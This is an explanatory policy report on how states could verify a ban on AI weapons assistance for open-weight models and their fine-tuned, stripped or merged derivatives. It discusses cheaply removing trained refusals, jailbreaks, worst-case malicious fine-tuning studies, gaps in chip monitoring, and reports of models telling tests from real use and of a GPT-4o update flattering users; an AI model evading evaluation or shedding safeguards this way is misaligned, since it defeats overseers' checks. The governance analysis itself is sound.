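# Open-Weight AI Models and Their Derivatives under a Ban on Weapons Assistance: What a State Can Verify

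## Open-weight models and what a weapons-assistance ban would ask of a state

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish such models. Anyone who downloads one can run it on their own machines, modify it and share the result. Under a weapons-assistance ban, states would commit to one another that AI models under their jurisdiction will not give material help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with major cyberattacks. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically bans AI weapons assistance, though governments are discussing related questions. If states did agree on a ban, each would have to give the others a compliance statement, a formal assurance that it is keeping the ban. It is fairly clear what that statement could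 contain for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but much less clear for one that strangers have copied and altered.

### Weights, releases and derivatives

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by many layers of other numbers, called weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next word. Developers find the weights through training, in which a computer goes through trillions of words, predicting each next word and adjusting the weights when its predictions are wrong. The result is a file containing the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights and takes up roughly 60 gigabytes, about as much as a large video game.

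With a closed model, the developer keeps that file. Users send questions to the developer's servers, or to those of a licensed host, and get answers back without ever touching the weights. With an open release, the developer puts the file on a model hub, a website that stores models for download, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. (Openness here concerns the weights. Many developers of open-weight models keep their training data to themselves.)

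Most people who modify a model have ordinary, legitimate reasons. Suppose a hospital in Portugal wants help drafting discharge letters. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a few thousand of its own letters, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A common shortcut is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a correction to them. If one layer holds a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the hospital trains two thin grids, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096), and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The two thin grids contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in *W*. They can be shared as a small separate file, which does nothing without the original model.

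The hospital's server may be too small for the model, so the technicians compress it by storing each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, 117 billion weights need 234 gigabytes; at 4 bits they need about 59. The technicians might also merge their version with one that another hospital made from the same original, by averaging the two sets of weights. Merging requires no training, and the resulting model derives from both versions. Each of these steps yields a derivative, a model made from another model's weights. Someone who wants a stripped model, one without its trained refusals, uses the same general tools as the hospital.

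In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them, so no weights pass from one model to the other. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek openly trained several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on answers from its own model R1 and published the results. Developers can also use answers from a closed model, so keeping its weights secret does not fully keep its abilities out of open models.

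The case for open weights rests on the same freedom to copy and change them. Outside researchers can examine a model's inner workings, which a closed service rarely permits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The paper also lists the spread of power away from a few companies as a benefit. Any hosting firm can offer an open-weight model, which puts pressure on prices. The Portuguese hospital keeps its patients' records in the building, and no foreign supplier can switch its model off. Countries and language communities without a large laboratory can build on someone else's work. A ban that required every developer to close its weights would give up most of these benefits, and few states would accept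 it, since the US and Chinese governments both promote open-weight developers as industrial policy.

### Uplift and how evaluators measure it

A ban on "material help" needs a way to measure help. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. If a share *p₁* of people succeed with the model and a share *p₀* succeed with only a search engine and a library, evaluators report the ratio *p₁*/*p₀* or the difference *p₁* − *p₀*. Uplift depends on what a person already has, so a model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

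Evaluators assess uplift in two ways. Knowledge benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers, which a model can complete in hours. They are cheap, but they test the model alone and don't measure how much it helps a person. Human trials randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, then compare the groups. These trials measure uplift more directly, but they are expensive and so slow that the models tested are often out of date by publication.

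Two trials from 2026 produced very different estimates of how much language models help novices with biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer biology questions on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. The estimated improvement was about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the model may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success.

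A model can probably supply knowledge much faster than it can supply practical laboratory skill. That is somewhat reassuring about novices, but less so about people who already have laboratory skills. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with the model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. No one seems to have run a comparable trial in which experts do the laboratory work.

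Developers have acted before this evidence is settled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A safeguard here is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters around the model, or leaving dangerous data out of training. The companies added these safeguards as a precaution, on a standard a good deal weaker than a finding of danger. That standard is also weaker than the positive assurance a state would have to give under a ban that the help is absent. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. The same report says that AI companies have caught criminals and state-linked groups using their systems in real operations.

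These judgments came from developers of closed models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If that lag held, then sometime in 2026 open-weight models would have reached roughly the level at which closed developers began adding safeguards in 2025. The estimates concern general ability, so applying them to biology is a guess.

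### What states have agreed so far

The nearest existing duties are in weapons treaties. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states must not in any way assist another state or an international organisation to make or acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is broader and forbids its members to assist anyone, in any way, to do what it prohibits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars the nuclear-weapon states from helping others to get nuclear weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires all UN members to withhold support from non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such efforts. None of these texts mentions AI, and it is open to interpretation whether a company that publishes a general-purpose model has "assisted" a stranger who later misuses it. No equivalent convention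 covers cyberattacks, for which UN members have mainly a set of voluntary norms from 2015.

Efforts aimed at AI itself have not yet produced a binding text. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Help with weapons of mass destruction is one of its suggested examples. By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, which Britain plans to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

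The United States and China matter most here because their companies build most of the leading models. They have begun talking about AI, but the talks are limited. In September 2026 they held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described these as among the small but useful steps from a summit without major breakthroughs. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council promised it "in" November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China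 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American agenda as sharing methods for testing models and setting up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a fuller version of the story, specifies testing before release, which is the part most relevant to open weights. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

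Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua's account of the meeting, report that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named "superintelligence", the administration's word for AI, as one area for cooperation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relays an NBC interview in which Trump said that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,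 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue was held as a separate session. The Xinhua account of Shenzhen does not mention one, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it only as scheduled for that month. The leaders' meeting may have taken its place. Neither government has announced a commitment on weapons assistance from any of these exchanges. Abiri argues that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This applies especially to open-weight models, because their developers control every copy only until release.

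### What a state could say about a closed model

Suppose the ban existed and a state had to account for one closed model whose developer sits on its territory. Drawing on what developers of such models already do, the compliance statement might make four claims:

- Evaluators tested the model before release, with its safeguards on and off, and found uplift below an agreed level when the safeguards were on.
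- Filters, which are separate programs that read requests and answers, block material about weapons.
- The developer knows who its customers are, watches accounts for signs of misuse and closes the ones that break its rules.
- If a danger comes to light, the developer can repair the model or switch it off for everyone.

Each claim has weaknesses. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Tests before release have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. None of the last three controls would apply to a thief who copied the weights.

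Still, the state knows which company runs the model and can find out where the servers are. It can demand logs, send inspectors, order a change and check that the change happened. Foreign partners would have to trust the state or get some access themselves. Researchers have proposed several ways to verify agreements on AI. The statement also describes a continuing activity, so the state can renew it every few months and correct it when it turns out to be wrong.

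### What fails once the weights are public

When a developer releases a model's weights, it first loses the power to withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which removed the faulty one from its service. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that has had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. (This figure counts downloads rather than users, and one firm's automated systems may fetch the same file many times.) OpenAI could delete its own page to make the model harder to find, but every existing copy would still work.

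Monitoring also fails, because an open-weight model running on a private computer sends no record of its use to anyone. The developer cannot identify users, look for suspicious patterns or close an account. The state would also see almost none of the model's use, so even a truthful declaration that it had seen no misuse would provide very little assurance.

Some safeguards sit outside the model, and others are trained into its weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and honest users may welcome it, but anyone else can choose not to run it. Trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can change them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can only aim to make the work onerous. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken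 a model's refusals, so the Portuguese hospital could make its model more likely to answer dangerous questions without intending to.

Unlike a domestic rule, an international ban can leave it unclear which state should report a model. Suppose a company in one country publishes the original release, the hospital in Portugal fine-tunes it and uploads the derivative, a hobbyist in Brazil merges that with another model, an American hub stores the result, and someone in a fifth country runs it. Casper and colleagues observe that such chains of modification and redistribution make it hard to settle who is accountable for harm. Under a ban that covers "models under a state's jurisdiction", up to five states could each have some reason to report the final model, and each could say that another state is responsible.

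The test result holds up better than the other three claims. Evaluators can examine the original release before publication, and anyone can later check that a copy matches the file they tested by using a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. A state could therefore say truthfully that a particular file gave particular results on a particular date. The hospital's derivative and the hobbyist's merge have different fingerprints, and the evaluators have tested neither.

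## The original release or its derivatives: what a compliance statement could cover

Whether a state must answer for such untested derivatives depends on the wording of the ban. Let *U(m)* be the uplift that a model *m* gives, measured as the ratio *p₁*/*p₀*, and let *T* be the level of uplift that the states agree to treat as material help. For an original release *m₀*, a state could make any of these claims:

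- Claim A, the release claim: the original release, as published, stays below the threshold, so *U(m₀)* < *T*.
- Claim B, the worst-case claim: every model that someone could make from the release for *c* dollars or less stays below the threshold. If *D(c)* is the set of all such models, including the unmodified release, then the highest *U(m)* in *D(c)* is less than *T*.
- Claim C, the territory claim: every derivative that anyone hosts or makes on the state's territory stays below the threshold.

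The worst-case claim implies the release claim, because leaving a model unmodified costs nothing. It doesn't imply the territory claim, because someone in the country may spend more than *c* on modifying a model. The territory claim can also hold while the worst-case claim fails, if a dangerous derivative is possible but nobody in the country has made or hosted it yet. A state with no AI company would still have to make the territory claim, because its residents can modify models from other countries.

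All three claims need a common *T*, which developers currently lack. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* gives an example from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. (Those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's risk tests, so the comparison is loose.)

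The states also need to agree on a baseline to compare each model with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns that small increases in risk can compound across releases that each look acceptable. Suppose each of ten releases makes success 10 percent more likely than it was with the tools available just before. After the tenth, a person is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely to succeed as before the first, yet every release would have passed with the threshold *T* set at 2. A treaty could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date.

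### One release at three prices

All the numbers in this example are invented. The states have set *T* at 2, so a model breaches the ban if it at least doubles a person's chance of success. A company publishes an open-weight model, and an all-knowing observer reports the uplift of the worst-case derivative at several budgets:

| Spent on modification | Highest uplift at that cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing (as published) | 1.1 |
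| $500 | 1.6 |
| $50,000 | 2.4 |
| $5 million | 4.0 |

The $500 pays for removing the model's trained refusals, which exposes information the model already contained, while the larger sums pay for further training that adds ability.

The release claim is true, since 1.1 is below 2. The worst-case claim is true if the treaty sets *c* at $500 and false if it sets *c* at $50,000 or $5 million.

A state that makes the territory claim doesn't know whether it is true. Suppose it has a list of 3,000 derivatives on servers in the country, tests 300 of them at random and finds none above the threshold. If 28 of the 3,000 were above it, the sample would miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). The state could report that dangerous derivatives are probably rare on its list, but the claim covers every derivative, including those that people keep on their own machines, which the list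 omits.

With *c* at $50,000, claim A is true, claim B is false, and claim C is undetermined for the same release on the same day.

### What it would take to check each claim

An evaluator can easily check the release claim by downloading the file, confirming its fingerprint and running the tests. But the score of 1.1 partly measures refusals, and a person planning an attack would use a version that doesn't refuse. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. Their framework reserves unrestricted release for models whose risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed their safeguards or maliciously fine-tuned them. This standard is close to the worst-case claim, and an open-weight developer helped write the framework.

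For the worst-case claim, the states would have to choose *c*. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups: ordinary users who leave the weights alone, skilled developers with one server and public tools, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. The example's three budgets correspond roughly to the last three groups. *c* has to reflect the most that anyone willing to share a stripped model might spend, including people who mean no harm, rather than what a typical criminal could afford. According to the framework, a professional team can strip a model and republish it, so once somebody has paid the $50,000, everyone else can download the result.

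Whatever budget the states choose will buy more each year. If the cost of a given modification halved annually, the $50,000 derivative would cost $500 after about 6.6 years. A state's worst-case claim at $500, true when it was made, would then be false, even though the file had not changed and nobody had broken a rule. The state could specify "at December 2026 prices", but a person who modifies the model in 2033 will pay 2033 prices.

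The worst-case claim also cannot be proved by testing, because it covers every derivative and nobody can list them all. Failed attempts to exceed the threshold make the claim more plausible, but one derivative above the threshold refutes it. The best-known attempt is by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The result did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level, and this contributed to the decision to publish. The margin was small on at least one measure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The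 experiment is good evidence of what one expert team could get out of the weights in August 2025, but a team with better data or a later method might get more.

No experiment can settle how much of this doubt is acceptable, so *c* and *T* would be political choices. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) cites a precedent from early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven. Neither figure came from seismologists, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept.

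The territory claim requires a census of models, and nuclear inspectors have something similar for nuclear material. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) describes how nuclear facilities give the International Atomic Energy Agency itemised lists of the type, quantity, form and location of their material, which the agency checks against its own measurements. This works because material that leaves a facility is then missing from it, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. For AI, Krawec proposes an inventory of data-centre hardware, not of models, and rates even that as low in feasibility for now because no central body exists to demand it.

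Records are poor even for derivatives that people share openly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes how safety information becomes detached from models as people modify and repost them. The paper suggests signed, machine-readable records that would follow a model from one version to the next. These would help a state track derivatives from honest uploaders. To find the others, it would have to search private computers, which would be extremely intrusive and would still miss some.

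### Which state should answer for a derivative

The case for holding the first developer's state responsible is partly practical. There is one company, the state knows where it is, and before publication the company controls every copy, so it can test, delay or withhold the model. With Z.AI's GLM-5.3, for example, Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The company also knows that people will modify what it publishes. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider the same choice for regulation in the EU and UK, and conclude that rules on first developers will have to address later modification, partly because modifiers are numerous, scattered worldwide and often lack information about the underlying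 model.

The best reply is that the first developer's state can't control what foreigners do. Williams and colleagues themselves accept that first developers can't predict or prevent every risky modification. If a state must answer for every derivative, however much it cost to make, its only safe course is to forbid open release. Even that may not help if a company in another country publishes a similar model.

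The case for holding the modifier's state responsible rests on causation and fairness. In the example, the company published a model with an uplift of 1.1, and someone else spent $50,000 to raise it to 2.4. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Nobody blames the Drupal project when a fraudster builds a website with its code. Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for a file's origin and integrity, product builders for what their systems may do, and users for deliberate misuse.

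But Buytaert also concedes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release might be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. In that case the principle of control leads back to the first developer. Modifiers may also be anonymous, and a state can't supervise people it can't identify. Acting against the model itself after publication has limited effect too. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a national ban would stop legitimate users while bad actors abroad simply downloaded the file. (The article still favours restrictions, and argues that removable safeguards are no excuse for leaving them out.)

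What a compliance statement could cover depends largely on whether a modification adds ability or uncovers it. Removing refusals for $500 adds no knowledge to the model. The knowledge behind the 1.6 was already in the weights on the day of release, and the first developer could have measured it. But the rise from 1.6 to 4.0 required data, skill and money that somebody else supplied.

A weapons treaty can place duties on both of the two states. The Biological Weapons Convention bans assistance, and its Article IV also requires each state to prevent prohibited activity on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. An AI ban could likewise include one duty about releases and another about activity on a state's territory.

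In the hard case, a company in state X publishes the weights, someone in state Y spends $50,000 to make the derivative with an uplift of 2.4, a hub in state Z hosts it, and someone in state W uses it to plan an attack. If the ban requires only the release claim, X complies and the other three have no original release to report, so all four can truthfully say they are keeping the ban. Under the worst-case claim, X is in breach if *c* is $50,000, but no state is in breach if *c* is $500. Under the territory claim, Y and Z are in breach, and so is W if running a private copy counts as hosting.

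Causation doesn't settle this by itself. *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates factual causation (the harm would not have happened but for the conduct) from legal causation (the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). The modification in Y passes the "but for" test, and the hosting in Z may too. The release in X also passes, though it might not if a comparable open model was available elsewhere, since the person in Y would have used that one. Somebody will almost certainly strip the refusals from a popular model, but a particular $5 million project is much harder to foresee. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars have done little to work out who is liable when harm from AI crosses borders.

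One workable rule would divide the duty at a cost of *c*. X would be responsible for anything that someone could make from the release for *c* or less, because such changes are cheap and foreseeable and X's developer could have tested for them. Y would be responsible for derivatives that cost more to make. Z would have to act on dangerous files that others report to it, and W would remain responsible for policing its own residents.

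Falling costs are a problem here too. If the treaty applied *c* at current prices, derivatives would keep moving from Y's share to X's, years after X could do anything about them. If it fixed *c* at the prices on the release date, X's duty would stay the same, but no developer would have tested for the modifications that became cheap later. That gap is probably easier to accept than a duty X cannot perform.

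### What the main verification proposals can see

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on monitoring chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons, including that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods, all for detecting unauthorised training runs or data centres. The prospects for such monitoring are fairly good. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable.

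*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a verification system in which inspectors count chips, data centres log their work, and checkers rerun part of that work on hardware both sides trust. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They designed these for "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of chips working for several months.

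Fine-tuning can take far less computation than a large training run. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on 10 million fragments therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. One high-end chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a single server with eight chips could finish in under half an hour. Two thousand such chips running for three months would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a million times as many.

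Lower thresholds would not close that gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above numerical limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations and start monitoring at 10²² operations or 16 H100s, a common data-centre chip. The fine-tuning run above falls below both monitoring thresholds, with less than 1/2,000 of the operations and half the chips.

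Hardware is also difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, which draws some 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better, but they seem unlikely to find every eight-chip server. These figures also leave out consumer graphics cards.

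Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Verifying small-scale use would require intruding on consumer hardware and using more precise methods, since a small violation can be indistinguishable from sampling noise. In their example of a rule about a frontier model's training data, their methods should be able to confirm that 90 percent of the data complies, but not necessarily 100 percent, and a small remainder could be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

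Two of their layers, the chip features and the network taps, might extend to small-scale use of a frontier model, but every copy of the weights would have to stay encrypted so that only monitored chips could read it. MIRI similarly suggests that monitoring every copy of a model may be possible if its weights stay secure in a small number of data centres, a condition that an open release cannot meet.

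Chip monitoring could still alert other states that a company is training a large open-weight model, which would give them time to ask for tests before the company publishes the weights. That would support the release claim and could leave time for worst-case testing. Chip monitoring would reveal almost nothing about what people do with the weights afterwards.

### Whether open weights make verification easier

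Openness also makes verification easier. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, argue that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China because researchers anywhere can check them, so neither country has to trust the other or build special infrastructure. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* describes open systems as easier to evaluate than closed ones.

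A foreign inspector testing a closed model has to worry that the company submitted a weaker model than the one it offers to users. MIRI describes secure hardware that could confirm the two are the same, but warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Inspection also exposes secrets, which is one of Daley's main reasons why arms control is difficult. Neither problem arises once the weights are public. A laboratory in India can download an American or Chinese model, check its fingerprint and test it with questions the developer has never seen.

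This argument is almost entirely right for the release claim. But as Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* points out, outsiders can't tell from the weights how the developer produced them. They can test what a model does, but they can't directly confirm a developer's statement that it left dangerous material out of the training data. Timing is a bigger problem. Unless the developer shares the weights early, foreign testers begin when everyone else does, and even if they find a breach on the second day, nobody can recall the copies.

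Openness helps less with the worst-case claim. Laboratories in many countries can try to build the worst-case derivative, and together they will probably search more thoroughly than the developer did. Any one of them could show that the claim is false. But if a laboratory announces that it has pushed a rival state's model above the threshold, it can't safely publish the derivative or explain how it made it. The accused state then has to take the result on trust or arrange a confidential demonstration. Both options require the trust between states that open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

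Under the territory claim, foreign testers can download derivatives from a public hub and examine them as they would an original release, so a state could not easily misdescribe what its hubs contain. But testers have no access to a derivative that its maker never uploads, and someone preparing an attack has good reason to keep theirs private.

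## What existing law says about responsibility for modified and re-exported models

Legislators and regulators have already decided who is responsible for a modified model, although none of them was writing a weapons-assistance ban. The European Union and California each set a threshold that works much like the cost *c* above, but measured it mainly in computing power. US export rules and Chinese service rules divide responsibility differently.

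### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, summarise its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model carries "systemic risk", the provider must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as carrying it. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking among the risks to assess, so the systemic-risk duties are the closest thing in EU law to a ban on weapons assistance.

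An open licence removes only some of these obligations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers of free and open-source models need not write technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, or developers who charge for the model, limit it to research or require firms with many users to get a separate licence.

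The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original as an indication of such a change.

For a model with 70 billion weights that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the one-third threshold is 10²⁴ operations. The fine-tuning run described earlier, on 10 million word fragments, uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly 1/240,000 of the threshold. Reaching it would take about 2.4 trillion fragments, a third as many as the original developer used.

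A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is some 8,000 times the compute used in the fine-tuning run.

The line can also be expressed in dollars. Suppose the hypothetical release with three modification budgets took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which puts the line at 10²⁴ operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is about 700,000 hours on one high-end chip, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The people who spent $500 and $50,000 would not become providers, but the one who spent $5 million probably would.

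The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computing power when the model is larger, and it wanted to treat people who modify small and large models equally. But the allowance then grows with the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 10²⁶ operations, a modifier could spend about $46 million on computing and still not be a provider. That may be tolerable in a law largely about documentation and risk management by big developers, but in a weapons ban it would give modifiers the most freedom with the models that are probably the most capable.

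### Who answers for a cheaply stripped model in the EU

The hospital in Portugal can fine-tune its model without becoming a provider, which is what the Commission intended. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The same rule covers someone who spends $500 on removing a model's refusals, so that person almost certainly owes nothing under the Act. (Other laws, including criminal ones, may still apply to them.)

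The first developer's duties depend on the original model. The original in the example took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates it as posing such a risk, the Act requires no one to check the original or its stripped derivative for weapons risk, and both can circulate in the EU.

The first developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life. The Commission's guidelines don't say explicitly that this duty covers versions whose safeguards others have removed, but their reasoning suggests that it does. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such changes alter the risk. A provider can easily foresee, however, that someone will remove a model's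 refusals for $500. Safeguards can help a provider meet its systemic-risk duties, but the Commission doesn't accept them as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class.

So for a large model, the first developer probably has the duty to anticipate that others can easily strip its safeguards, and no one has to account for each stripped copy afterwards. The code of practice takes a similar approach. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and instead emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

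The Commission could still argue that someone who strips a model's refusals is a provider, even if doing so takes almost no computing power. The one-third figure is only an indication, and removing refusals might significantly change the model's systemic risk. However, the Commission's own FAQ describes the figure as if it were the whole test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A hobbyist would have another defence, because the Act concerns models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge.

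The rules are harder to apply to merged models. The guidelines count the computing power used to train every model in a merge toward the merged model's total. If a hobbyist averages two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which crosses the systemic-risk threshold although neither original did. Averaging takes almost no computing power, so it is unclear whether the hobbyist has become a provider with the full set of duties.

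Distillation has the opposite effect, because a developer need not count the computing power used to train the stronger model. If that model's answers are not public, the developer must count the computing power used to generate them, but this is usually far less. A distilled model can therefore stay below 10²⁵ operations even when much of its ability comes from a model well above that threshold.

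### Models that cross the EU's borders, and enforcement

The Act covers any developer whose model reaches the EU market, wherever the developer is. If a Chinese company uploads a model to an American hub and people in the EU can download it, the company, not the hub, is the provider. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU, a firm that builds the model into a product for sale there becomes the provider. The Act isn't an export control, and it seems to place no duty on someone in Portugal who makes a derivative and supplies it only to users in Brazil.

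The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The guidelines also mention recalls, which for an open-weight model could end commercial hosting in the EU but would not affect private copies.

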